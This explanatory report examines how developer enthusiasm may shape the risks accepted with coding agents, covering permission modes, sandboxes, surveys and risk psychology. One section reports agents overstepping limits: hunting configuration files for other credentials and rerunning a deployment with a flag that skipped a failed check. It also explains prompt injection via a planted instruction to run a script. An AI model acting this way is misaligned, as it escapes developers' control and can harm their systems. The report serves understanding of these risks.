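# How enthusiasm shapes the risks developers accept with autonomous coding agents

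## Coding agents, permission prompts and what accepting a risk means

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out software tasks in several steps, editing files and running commands itself. It takes a request in ordinary language and keeps working, often on the developer's own computer, until the task looks finished. Earlier AI programming tools mostly suggested lines of code for a person to accept. Widely used agents in late 2026 include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI.

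All of these can pause for the developer's approval before a consequential action, and all let the developer turn the pauses off. Many developers do so, wholly or in part. Some may do it out of enthusiasm, meaning they enjoy the tools and are excited about what the tools make possible, while others may have less emotional reasons. The setting looks the same either way, so usage figures alone are not enough to tell whether enthusiasm influenced the choice.

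### From a request to a permission prompt

A function with a small bug might return nothing when it receives empty input, instead of raising an error. *Claude Code*, a guide from the Gnosis Research Center, a university research group, gives a request to fix this kind of bug as a model of a clear instruction. The request names the function, describes the right behaviour and asks for a unit test, a short program that checks one behaviour.

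The developer types the request in the project's folder. The language model inside the agent cannot act on the computer directly. It proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a command, and the surrounding program carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next action. The agent finds the function, opens the file and drafts a fix. So far it has needed no approval, even in Manual mode, Claude Code's strictest setting, because Anthropic lets the agent read files inside the project freely.

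Before the edit, however, the program stops and shows a permission prompt, a request for the developer's approval. Once the developer approves, the agent's next step is to run the new test, which takes a shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system. Unless something restricts it, a shell command has all the powers of the developer's own account. A second prompt appears. The test fails, so the agent edits again. It also has to download a missing package and send the finished fix to the team's shared repository. Each of these steps may bring another prompt, and one minor repair can easily produce half a dozen.

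In *Manage approvals and permissions*, part of the documentation for Copilot in the VS Code editor, Microsoft tells developers to check a tool's input every time before approving it. But a prompt shows the command, and the developer has to work out what it will do. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about these decisions. One interviewee had approved an action, and the agent did something different from what they expected.

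### Levels of permission

The strictest permission setting requires the developer to approve each action. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the company deprecated its "Ask Every Time" mode in May 2026, but developers can get the same effect by leaving the list of approved commands empty.

An always-allow rule is a saved setting that lets the agent perform one kind of action without asking again. A developer prompted to approve `npm run build` in VS Code can allow it once, for the session or permanently, and can extend the approval to the same command with other arguments. A rule's wording determines how much the agent can do without approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a rule that allows any Python command is practically equivalent to one that allows every shell command. A Python script can delete files or contact a server, as a shell command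 can.

Automatic editing goes further. In Claude Code's `acceptEdits` mode, the agent changes files in the project without prompting, and the developer reviews the changes afterwards. Despite its name, the mode also covers common file commands inside the project, including `rm`, which deletes files. Gemini CLI's auto-edit mode is narrower because, according to Google's *Core concepts*, every shell command still needs confirmation.

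Claude Code's auto mode removes most of the remaining prompts by having a separate AI model, the classifier, decide which risky actions to block. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees the developer's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's commentary, so that the agent cannot persuade it to allow an action. By default, the classifier stops the agent from deploying to production, sending secrets to outside servers and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the ordinary prompts return. Anthropic reports that auto mode caught more dangerous commands in testing than people did, but still advises developers to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

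Bypass mode turns off permission prompts. Developers often call it YOLO mode, for "you only live once". Claude Code still keeps a few checks in this mode, such as a prompt before a recognised command to delete the whole home directory, but a developer can disable that prompt too. The first time someone starts Claude Code in bypass mode, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for whatever the agent does unchecked. The program saves the answer and skips the dialog in later sessions.

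Coding agents start new sessions with different default permissions. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a default for Codex that lets the agent work inside the project folder without asking, blocks network access, and prompts the user when the agent needs to go beyond those limits.

| Tool | Where a new session starts | Approval by a model | Bypass mode | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
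| Claude Code | Auto mode | Auto mode | `--dangerously-skip-permissions` | Anthropic |
| Codex | Free action in the project folder, prompts beyond it | Auto-review | Full access, or `--yolo` | OpenAI |
| Cursor | Auto-review | Auto-review | Run Everything | Cursor |
| Copilot in VS Code | Manual permissions | Assisted permissions | Allow all | Microsoft |
| Gemini CLI | Prompts before file writes and shell commands | None among its main modes | YOLO | Google |

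According to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*, the company cut off individual accounts from Gemini CLI on June 18, 2026 and directed those users to its Antigravity products. In the command-line version of Antigravity, users review each file change by default.

These defaults make it harder to infer developers' attitudes from their settings. A developer who installs Claude Code and changes nothing lets a model decide most approvals, while one who does the same with Copilot gets manual prompts. Employers can also take the choice away. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced that administrators can forbid Copilot's bypass mode across a company. Developers do choose bypass mode deliberately, though, and Anthropic counted a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions starting in it in 2026.

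### The same mode on two machines

A permission mode determines whether the agent asks for permission before acting. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and credentials the agent can reach, and therefore how much damage its actions can do. The two controls are separate, and the products combine them in different ways.

In Codex, a developer can turn off approval prompts but keep the sandbox, so the agent never asks for approval but still cannot write outside the project. The `--yolo` flag removes both. In VS Code, a sandbox that the developer has enabled still restricts terminal commands under "Allow all", but it does not cover every tool, and Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* notes that the Copilot sandbox permits outbound network traffic by default. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes replacing the human reviewer with a model as "a reviewer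 swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox restrictions stay the same.

Suppose a developer runs an agent in bypass mode inside a disposable container, a sealed-off environment that behaves like a separate computer. The container holds a copy of the code but no passwords, and it has no internet connection. If the agent mistakenly deletes everything it can reach, the developer starts a new container and loses perhaps an hour's work.

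Now the same developer runs the same agent, with the same flag, on a laptop that holds personal files, the login for a cloud account and a key to the company's production database, which customers depend on. On this machine, the same command can erase the home directory. A different mistake could alter customer records without a prompt first.

Anthropic tells developers to use bypass mode only in isolated environments, and the Gnosis guide adds that these environments should have no access to secrets or production systems. OpenAI warns that a malicious project can still steal anything available inside a container, including the developer's Codex credentials.

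A developer who keeps every permission prompt on but approves them without reading, on a laptop that holds a production key, may well run more risk than one who bypasses all prompts in an empty container. Anyone comparing the two from a log of permission modes alone would rank them in the wrong order.

### How an agent causes harm

Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents with its own agents, and the pattern it describes most often is overeagerness, in which the agent understands the goal but goes further than the developer would have allowed. One agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials that might work. Another retried a deployment that had failed a preliminary check, using a flag that skipped the check. This behaviour looks like resourcefulness and has no hostile motive, so a developer who likes resourceful tools may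 be slow to see it as a problem.

An agent can also misjudge what an action affects. It may mistake a shared database for a test copy, or a colleague's branch for its own. When an Anthropic employee typed "cancel my job", the agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. A permission prompt gives weak protection here because the command is ordinary and only its target is wrong.

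In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, a file or a tool's output, and the agent follows them instead of the developer's request. For example, a page of documentation might contain an instruction to download and run a script. The developer never sees the instruction, only the agent's odd behavior. In bypass mode, the agent runs the script immediately, without asking for permission.

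Anthropic lists one more possibility, a model that pursues a goal of its own, and wrote that it did not see this in practice.

### Perceiving, accepting and being exposed

Risk perception is a person's judgment of how likely and how bad a harm is. Risk acceptance is going ahead despite the possible harm, whether or not the person judged it correctly. Actual exposure is the harm that could follow, given what the agent can reach, how often it errs and whether anyone would catch its errors in time.

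Perceived risk, actual exposure and the decision to accept a risk do not always match. One developer uses bypass mode in an empty container and correctly thinks the danger is small. A colleague runs the same command on a laptop, having forgotten that a configuration file there contains a cloud key. The colleague perceives just as little risk but is exposed to far more. A third developer remembers the key but goes ahead anyway because of a deadline in an hour. All three accepted a risk, but only the second misjudged it.

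Practitioners' answers to Salerno and colleagues suggest that their willingness to accept a risk depends partly on how exposed they are. Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 82.2% said they were more willing to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. These answers are self-reported and come from a sample recruited through professional contacts and social media. Default settings can also undercut the limits developers say they set. Cursor's default lets the agent read files outside the project without approval, so a developer who would refuse a request to open a private file may never receive one.

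Perception may also be unreliable. In the survey, 73.0% of respondents said they fully understood what their agents do, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, described a partial understanding or none.

Enthusiasm could affect the risks a developer accepts in three ways. It could raise the benefit they expect. Someone excited about a large job finishing overnight loses more when the agent stops to wait for approval, and may let it run without checks despite seeing the danger clearly. Enthusiasm could also lower the risk the developer sees, so that giving an agent access to the same laptop and the same key seems safer than it is. Or it could make the developer check the agent's work less closely, which doesn't require a decision to take a risk. A developer could leave the prompts on and be ready to refuse any dangerous command they noticed, but still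 approve one without reading it.

Each route would leave different evidence. If enthusiasm works through expected benefit, enthusiasts should estimate the danger about as well as anyone else but proceed more often. If it works through perception, they should give lower estimates for the same setup. If it works through attention, they could give the same estimates as everyone else but catch fewer bad commands. That difference would not show up in a questionnaire, but it could show up in an experiment with planted commands.

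In a study by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, but interviewees attributed this to familiarity and the large number of prompts. Enthusiasm is not among the main influences reported in the study. Developers may also let an agent act unchecked because the time saved outweighs the likely damage, because they trust its record, because constant prompts have worn out their attention, or because they are under pressure from a deadline, an employer or colleagues.

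## How often developers let agents act unchecked, and which developers do

Most developers say they keep coding agents supervised. For *Agents on a leash* (2026), Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April 2026. Of these, 59% used agents at work, up from 31% in its 2025 survey, and 37% used them daily, up from 14%. But 63% rarely or never let an agent run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval.

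A developer could truthfully deny using autopilot and still check very little, by relying on always-allow rules or approving prompts without reading them. The survey gives a rough idea of how many developers have stopped approving actions altogether, but it does not measure how carefully the others check actions before approving them.

The respondents are also volunteers. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that Stack Overflow promotes its annual survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent users of the site are more likely to see it. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) collected 30,903 responses, but a larger sample does not correct for this self-selection.

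Developers became less worried about agents during a period when agent use grew. Stack Overflow found that the share of respondents who strongly agreed that security was a barrier to using agents fell from 56% to 44%, and the share who said the same of accuracy fell from 57% to 47%. Daily users were a little less worried than others. Enthusiasm could explain this pattern by making the tools feel safer, but the tools may also have improved, or worried developers may use agents less.

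### What usage records add

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of what people did in interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, rather than survey answers. Among people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, users with fewer than 50 sessions ran the agent on full auto-approve, with no manual approval, about 20% of the time. At 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

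Claude Code asked for approval by default in that period, so even new users had to change their settings to auto-approve a session. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as a sign of growing trust, but adds that some users may be adjusting the product to their preferences as they get to know it.

The people at the far end of this curve are unusually heavy users. Anyone who signed up after September 19 and reached 750 sessions by mid-February, when the study came out, had averaged about five sessions a day. If people who like working without approval prompts are also the ones who keep using the agent heavily, the auto-approve rate would rise with the number of sessions even if no one ever changed a setting.

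Heavy users may well include many enthusiasts, but they also include people whose jobs now consist largely of directing agents. In a later analysis, Anthropic put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. In the February study, users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic concludes that people approve each action in advance at first, and later let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

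If that is right, developers are still checking many auto-approved sessions. But the records show only interruptions, so a developer who watched a turn closely and was satisfied cannot be told apart from one who was away from the screen. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as the study acknowledges, and those need more human input anyway.

Users' reasons for interrupting agents have little to do with danger. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions for the study by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which may include some overreach. In the other common cases, users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task.

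Interruptions also come too late to prevent some kinds of harm. A developer can interrupt an agent that has spent ten minutes rewriting the wrong part of a program, but has little chance of stopping a command that deletes a folder in under a second. A permission prompt would have held that command until the developer answered.

Supervising agents becomes more demanding as they work for longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes by early January, up from less than 25 minutes in late September. This growth was smooth across model releases, so better models probably do not explain all of it. Users may also have become more trusting or more ambitious.

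Step-by-step approval declines partly because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, whatever the developer feels about the tool. Anthropic also examined its public API, which other companies use to build agents on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones.

Most individual actions were also low-stakes. The company estimated that only 0.8% of actions on the API were irreversible, although Claude made the classifications and only about half of the traffic was software engineering. A developer who stops checking routine actions may therefore lose little protection on most of them. The danger is that the developer could easily miss the rare action that does lasting damage among hundreds of harmless ones.

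Newer figures from Anthropic show that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created an always-allow rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. According to the company, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python that give an agent nearly the same power. It is unclear from the announcement whether these two percentages are of all active users or only of those with a rule. In the first case, almost half of active users had effectively given the agent full shell access, and in the second, about a quarter had.

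The same announcement reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That group includes both developers who stopped prompts for one harmless test command and developers who turned off every prompt on a laptop full of passwords. The quarter of sessions that started in bypass mode is a better measure of how often people turn off all prompts, though it gives more weight to developers who run more sessions.

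Counts from after August 14, when Anthropic began making auto mode the default, will reveal even less about what users chose.

### Always-allow rules in published files

Claude Code saves a developer's permissions for a project in a settings file, which some developers publish with their code. The cybersecurity company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 of these files from public GitHub projects and counted their always-allow rules.

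| Command the rule covers | Share of files | What the agent can do without asking |
|---|---|---|
| `find` | 29.0% | Search for files and, through one option, run other commands |
| `rm` | 22.2% | Delete files and folders |
| `curl` | 21.3% | Download from the web or send data out |
| `git push` | 19.7% | Send code changes to a shared repository |
| Python | 14.5% | Run any Python script |
| Node | 14.4% | Run any JavaScript program |
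| `bash` | 2.6% | Run any shell command |

These permissions are more dangerous in combination. After a successful prompt injection, an agent that can download a file, run it and push code could spread malicious code from one project to others. UpGuard also notes that the agent may have access to all of the developer's repositories, including an employer's, even if the rule was set for a small personal project.

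The company's headline, that one in five developers gives the agent "unrestricted" access, goes further than these counts support. "Unrestricted" describes some rules reasonably well, such as those for Python, but most of the rules found in about a fifth of files each permit one kind of command. The company also counted files rather than developers.

UpGuard counts the 4,101 settings files with a rule for `rm` as 4,101 users, but a developer can have a separate file for each project, so someone with ten public projects could be counted ten times. The people behind these files are also unusual, because developers normally keep such files out of shared code. Those who publish them may be less experienced, less careful or working on hobby projects with nothing to protect.

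The files could also understate how often agents act unchecked, because a developer who always starts Claude Code in bypass mode does not need always-allow rules and may have an almost empty file.

A rule also gives little information about the developer's decision to add it. After a developer has approved similar commands several times, Claude Code offers to save a rule, and the proposed wording can cover the command with any arguments. Some rules in the sample may come from one click in the middle of a task. UpGuard writes that many users allowed `find` without realising that it can run other commands, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from a settings file.

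Only 1.1% of the files contained a rule forbidding anything. But Claude Code at that time asked before running any shell command that needed approval, unless a rule allowed it, so a developer who had forbidden nothing could still have seen a prompt before the agent did anything dangerous.

UpGuard concludes that many developers put convenience ahead of security and treat the agent as an extension of their own hands. Both are reasonable guesses about motive, but testing them requires asking developers.

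### Careful with code, less careful with actions

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked developers how closely they look at the actions they approve. They recruited current users of coding agents over five weeks in August and September 2026, first through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and then through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Each participant could receive six dollars.

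The researchers received 583 submissions and kept 203. They first removed 122, mostly because the answers were incomplete, duplicated others or failed an attention check. Five of the 122 came from respondents who identified themselves as bots or language models. They then excluded 251 completed in under 13 minutes, and seven more after reading them individually, including one with a written answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

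All 251 fast submissions came through the social media channel, where only 124 of 492 passed the screening. The strict cut-off is understandable because people can use software to fill in paid surveys. But it may also have removed real developers in a hurry, and people who rush through a questionnaire may also rush through permission prompts. If so, the survey would understate how often developers approve actions without looking. The main results pointed in the same direction in both recruitment channels, though.

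The remaining respondents lived in 25 countries, and nearly two-thirds of the respondents lived in the United States. They had used agents for a median of 12 months, and half used them every day. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more interested in agents than other developers. The sample therefore probably contains few people who dislike agents.

Respondents said how often they approved each of seven kinds of action without close review. Sixty-four percent often did so for at least one kind, but the share for any single kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. The typical respondent therefore approved some kinds of action quickly and looked harder at others.

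That is compatible with Stack Overflow's finding that most people rarely use autopilot. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% said they required approval or a warning before risky actions, and many respondents must have kept these prompts but still often approved some actions without close review.

Developers who reviewed their agents' code carefully did not reliably review actions carefully too. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.42), where 1 means no difference between the groups. The survey was too small to rule out a real difference in either direction, but its results don't suggest that careful code reviewers are a separate, much safer group.

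Respondents who inspected diffs, which show which lines of code changed, less often approved four sensitive kinds of action without close review. These included reading secret files and running destructive commands. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. A permission prompt usually doesn't include such a preview.

Loose approval can be sensible for a familiar command in a safe environment, and Wu and colleagues treat it as a reported habit, not an error. They did not ask about always-allow rules, so someone who had already switched off most prompts would have had fewer prompts to approve carelessly.

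The survey partly tests the idea that experienced users replace approval with active watching. In it, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. Their most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. People mostly intervened to steer the work, as in Anthropic's records.

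Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers make up for giving agents more autonomy by reviewing actions more closely or using more safeguards. They compared autonomy in 11 development activities with approval of the seven kinds of action. In 48 of the 77 combinations, developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved more without close review. None of the 110 comparisons between autonomy and safeguards showed a reliable link.

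### Knowing about incidents

Most respondents were very or extremely concerned about agents leaking secrets (68%) or running unsafe commands (62%). And 73% knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, such as agent-written code with secrets stored in it. Ignorance of the danger therefore does not explain loose approval well in this group.

Of the 147 respondents who knew of at least one incident, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported no incident or concern. After Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and for how they had been recruited, the odds of approval without close review were still 2.76 times as high in the group that knew of incidents (confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78).

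The survey measured awareness of incidents and approval habits at the same time, so it can't show that hearing about incidents makes developers careless. The approval habits may have come first. Developers who let an agent do more without checking have more chances to see it do something alarming, and that experience would count as awareness.

Deep involvement with agents could also lead a developer to give both answers. A developer who runs several agents at once faces more prompts than one who runs a single agent for an hour, and probably hears more about what can go wrong. The adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents captures only part of this difference, because it doesn't include how many prompts they see in a day, how many agents they run or how closely they follow the subject.

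Enthusiasm could be one of the missing factors. An excited developer may read everything about agents, including accounts of serious failures, and also enjoy letting them run. This would produce the same association even if awareness had no effect on caution. Some respondents may also have been more inclined to tick boxes or choose high ratings, although the association remained when the researchers excluded 12 people who gave the same answer for every kind of action.

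The finding gives reason to doubt that information alone would make these developers check more. Greater concern was associated with some privacy precautions, such as removing sensitive details from a request, but with none of the safeguards in the survey. Developers working on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported requiring less approval than other developers did for six of the seven kinds of action.

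Enthusiasm could still affect how developers perceive risk. Someone can worry about unsafe commands in general and still believe their own agent is unlikely to run one on their project. The questions about concern did not cover how dangerous respondents thought a particular action would be on a particular machine.

### Which developers allow more

Wu and colleagues also asked how independently respondents let agents work, on a scale from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). For testing, 53% of those who rated it chose 4 or 5, compared with 34% for planning. Answers for each activity ranged from 1 to 5, and even in planning, 13% let the agent work independently.

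Ratings varied far more with the developer than with the kind of work. Differences between developers' average ratings explained 27.6% of the variance, a measure of how widely the ratings spread, while differences between activities explained 2.1%.

Neither of these averages accounts for the remaining 70.3%. It includes individual patterns, such as a developer trusting an agent with tests but never with planning, and inconsistency in how people answer. The 27.6% has no single known cause. Enthusiasm might contribute to it, as might an employer's rules, a product's default settings or a habit of choosing high numbers in surveys. Many agents also apply one permission setting to a whole session or project, which makes it inconvenient to adjust permissions to each task's risk.

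In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at personal traits by surveying developers at Microsoft. They emailed 8,000 developers, received 1,193 responses and analysed 448. They excluded 412 people whose written answers had too little content, and others who had left the survey incomplete, failed an attention check or had no experience with AI.

Participants described where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years and what they did not want it to handle. Three language models from different companies sorted the answers into five levels of autonomy, from no AI involvement to AI acting on its own. Two researchers classified a sample by hand, and their classifications closely matched the models'.

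In 74% of the answers, developers wanted AI to do no more than produce work for them to approve before it took effect. In 10%, they would let AI proceed unless they objected, and in 16% they accepted full automation.

Developers who were more tolerant of risk accepted more autonomy, as did those with more experience with AI. An increase of one standard deviation in risk tolerance went with a rise of 0.33 in accepted autonomy on the statistical model's scale, and the same increase in AI experience went with a rise of 0.26. The coefficient for technophilia, a liking for new technology, was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Years of software engineering experience made no detectable difference either.

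The same traits were associated with whether developers accepted making their approval optional, the study's closest equivalent to turning off permission prompts. More risk-tolerant developers had higher odds of accepting this (odds ratio 1.46). Technophilia showed no clear association (odds ratio 1.06, confidence interval 0.78 to 1.45).

This is evidence against the simple explanation that developers hand over control because they love technology. But technophilia is broad, and a developer may be excited about coding agents without caring about other gadgets, or the reverse. The statistical model also included AI experience, so if technophiles adopt AI tools sooner and become more permissive by using them, that part of technophilia's effect would appear as an effect of experience.

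Enjoying programming may make developers less willing to give agents autonomy. Choudhuri and colleagues asked how strongly people identified with each task, which included enjoying it for its own sake. The more they identified with a task, the less autonomy they accepted for AI. One participant wanted to keep writing code because they enjoyed solving the problems themselves. A developer can be excited about agents and also enjoy programming, and the two feelings may have opposite effects on how much autonomy they allow.

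Developers who found a task more demanding were more willing to let AI decide without their approval, so workload, and not just emotion, may explain their choice. One participant who accepted full automation wrote, "As much as I love coding, there is simply too much work to do."

All the traits, task ratings and task categories together explained about 7% of the variance in accepted autonomy. Adding a personal baseline for each developer raised the figure to 49%. As in the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers clearly differ, but much of the reason is still unknown. The Microsoft answers also describe what developers want in the coming years. A developer who would like AI to run tests unsupervised in 2028 may still approve every command today, and one who insists on approving commands may do so without checking them.

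### The missing test of enjoyment

In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 72% of respondents agreed that agents made coding more enjoyable. The researchers found little connection between enjoyment and either how demanding people found supervision or how often agents caused them problems. Respondents also reported how closely they reviewed the agent's actions, but the researchers do not report comparing those answers with enjoyment, which would have directly tested whether people who enjoy agents approve actions more loosely.

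The closest result is that half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who agreed more strongly tended to feel more pressure to keep up with others, but the correlation was weak (0.207). The researchers do not report how agreement correlated with enjoyment.

A correlation between enjoyment and loose approval would be useful, but it would not explain the link. Enjoyment might make developers less careful, skipping approval prompts might make the work more enjoyable, or a long run without accidents might produce both. Following the same developers from their first weeks with an agent would help by showing whether enjoyment rises before or after they stop checking.

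The available counts use different units and describe different groups of people.

| Source | What it counts | In whom | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, April 2026 | Reported use of agents and of autopilot | 1,100 developers and other professionals who chose to answer | How closely people check what they approve |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Full auto-approve and interrupted turns | Claude Code users who signed up after September 19, 2025 | Whether users were watching, or why they changed settings |
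| Anthropic, June 2026 | Always-allow rules, any past use of bypass mode, and sessions starting in it | Claude Code users | What the agent could reach, or what users felt about it |
| UpGuard | Always-allow rules | 18,470 settings files published on GitHub | How many developers the files represent, or how they use the agent |
| Wu and colleagues | Reported autonomy and approval without close review | 203 current users of coding agents | What causes loose approval, or whether enjoyment goes with it |
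| Choudhuri and colleagues | The most autonomy developers say they would accept | 448 Microsoft developers | What they allow in practice, or the effect of enthusiasm for agents in particular |

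## How liking a technology lowers the risk people see in it

Psychologists have studied for decades how people's liking for a technology relates to the risk they see in it, with examples such as nuclear power, pesticides and food preservatives. Their best-known explanation is the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of a thing from their overall feeling about it. Researchers who surveyed developers about coding agents have not reported whether those who enjoy the tools most also see the least danger in them. If the shortcut applies to coding agents, a developer who loves the tool will see less danger in it than a colleague who has the same laptop and permission settings but doesn't share that feeling.

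### One feeling behind two judgments

Risk and benefit are different properties, but they tend to rise together in the real world. A very useful activity may be dangerous or safe, but a useless one is rarely very dangerous, because societies ban most activities that carry great danger and little benefit. Coding agents fit this pattern because an agent with access to more files and systems can do more work and also cause more damage.

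In surveys, people tend to rate a technology or activity as less risky when they see it as more beneficial. They rate vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as high in benefit and low in risk, and smoking, alcohol and food additives as low in benefit and high in risk. In 1994, the psychologists Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that people who liked an activity tended to rate its risks as low and its benefits as high, and people who disliked it did the reverse.

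In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed a model of how feelings about a technology shape judgments of it. In their model, thinking of a technology brings to mind images that carry good or bad feelings from past experience. A person asked how risky the technology is consults their overall feeling instead of working through the ways it could go wrong, and they consult the same feeling when asked about its benefits. Someone who likes a technology therefore rates its risks as low and its benefits as high, without inferring one from the other.

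The shortcut saves effort, so people should rely on it most when a question is complicated or when they have little time to think.

Alhakami and Slovic's results also had an explanation that doesn't involve emotion. People asked about risk might weigh the dangers against the benefits and report the net result. For example, a developer who believes that an agent has a small chance of deleting something important but saves ten hours a week might call it "not very" risky, meaning that it is worth using. Another developer who sees the same danger but expects to save only ten minutes might call the agent risky. Answers like these would also make reported risk fall as reported benefit rises. Finucane and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether feeling was involved.

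### Rating hazards against the clock

The first experiment relied on the idea that weighing pros and cons takes longer than going by a feeling. Fifty-four psychology students at the University of Western Australia rated the risks and benefits to Australian society of 23 items, including cars, chemical plants and bicycles, on seven-point scales. The researchers randomly assigned 28 of them to a group that had 5.2 seconds for each rating, after which the computer beeped until they answered. The other 26 had no time limit.

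For each item, the researchers then checked whether students who saw more benefit than their classmates also saw less risk. A correlation of −1 would mean the two ratings were perfect opposites, and 0 would mean they had no linear relation. The average correlation was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. The correlation was more negative under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items. For alcohol, it was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without it. Mobile phones were an exception, at −0.36 under time pressure and −0.44 without it.

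The evidence was weaker when Finucane and colleagues looked at each student's ratings across the whole list. They left out cigarettes and solar power, whose extreme ratings strongly influenced the results. The average correlation within a student was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without, a difference that only "approached significance" (p = 0.05). The test was one-tailed, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and a two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.1.

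With fewer than 30 students in each group, these correlations are imprecise. The experiment gives some evidence that hurrying makes people treat risk and benefit as opposites, but the researchers did not measure the students' feelings about the items. Hurried students may also have made a cruder overall judgment of each item.

A developer who gets a permission prompt in the middle of a task often answers it in a few seconds. If the finding carries over, liking the agent should matter most in these quick decisions. But the students rated broad categories such as "pesticides", whereas a developer sees a specific command and may know exactly what it does.

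### Hearing only about the benefits

In their second experiment, Finucane and colleagues asked 213 students at the University of Oregon to rate nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. The students then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Depending on their group, they read that the benefits were high, the benefits were low, the risks were high or the risks were low. The text on the high benefits of nuclear power explained that it could meet growing demand for electricity without imported oil, but did not discuss safety.

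Information about a technology's risks also changed how people judged its benefits. Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61, as the researchers intended. They also raised their benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text described no new benefits.

Students' reactions varied more than the averages suggest. The texts shifted the targeted judgment in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other judgment moved as the model predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%.

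Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. They used the original texts, registered their plans in advance and analysed the ratings with a statistical model that accounts for each person giving several ratings.

| What participants read | Judgment the text left out | Predicted change | Average change on a ten-point scale |
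|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits are high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |
| Risks are high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |

The result for high benefits applies most closely to enthusiasm for coding agents. People who read only about a technology's advantages came to see it as less risky. A developer who watches an agent build a working program in an afternoon is in a similar position, because they have seen much of what the agent can do but learned little about the risk that it will delete something.

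The change was modest, though, and part of it might have happened without the text. No group in the analysis rated the technologies twice without reading a text in between, so it is unclear how much ratings drift on their own. The group that read about low benefits also lowered its risk ratings, by 0.14 points. The difference between the two groups, 0.48 points, may be a fairer estimate of how much praise for a technology lowers the risk people see in it.

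Contrary to the prediction for low benefits, participants accepted that the technologies were less useful than they had thought but did not see them as more dangerous. The original experiment had shown signs of the same problem. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news of low benefits may not be enough to change people's feelings, or that people may know that useless technologies are seldom very risky. A developer who finds an agent disappointing may likewise not see it as more dangerous, even if liking it would have made it seem safer.

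Efendic and colleagues also asked the American participants how pleasant they felt. The negative relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit was slightly stronger among those in a better mood. But few participants felt bad, and the researchers measured mood without trying to change it. A developer's general mood is also different from how much they like a particular tool.

### Is feeling the cause?

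Neither experiment proves that feeling connects judgments of risk and benefit. Finucane and colleagues changed the information people had and assumed that their feelings changed with it. Efendic and colleagues confirmed that information about one can change judgments of the other, but they say they did not test why.

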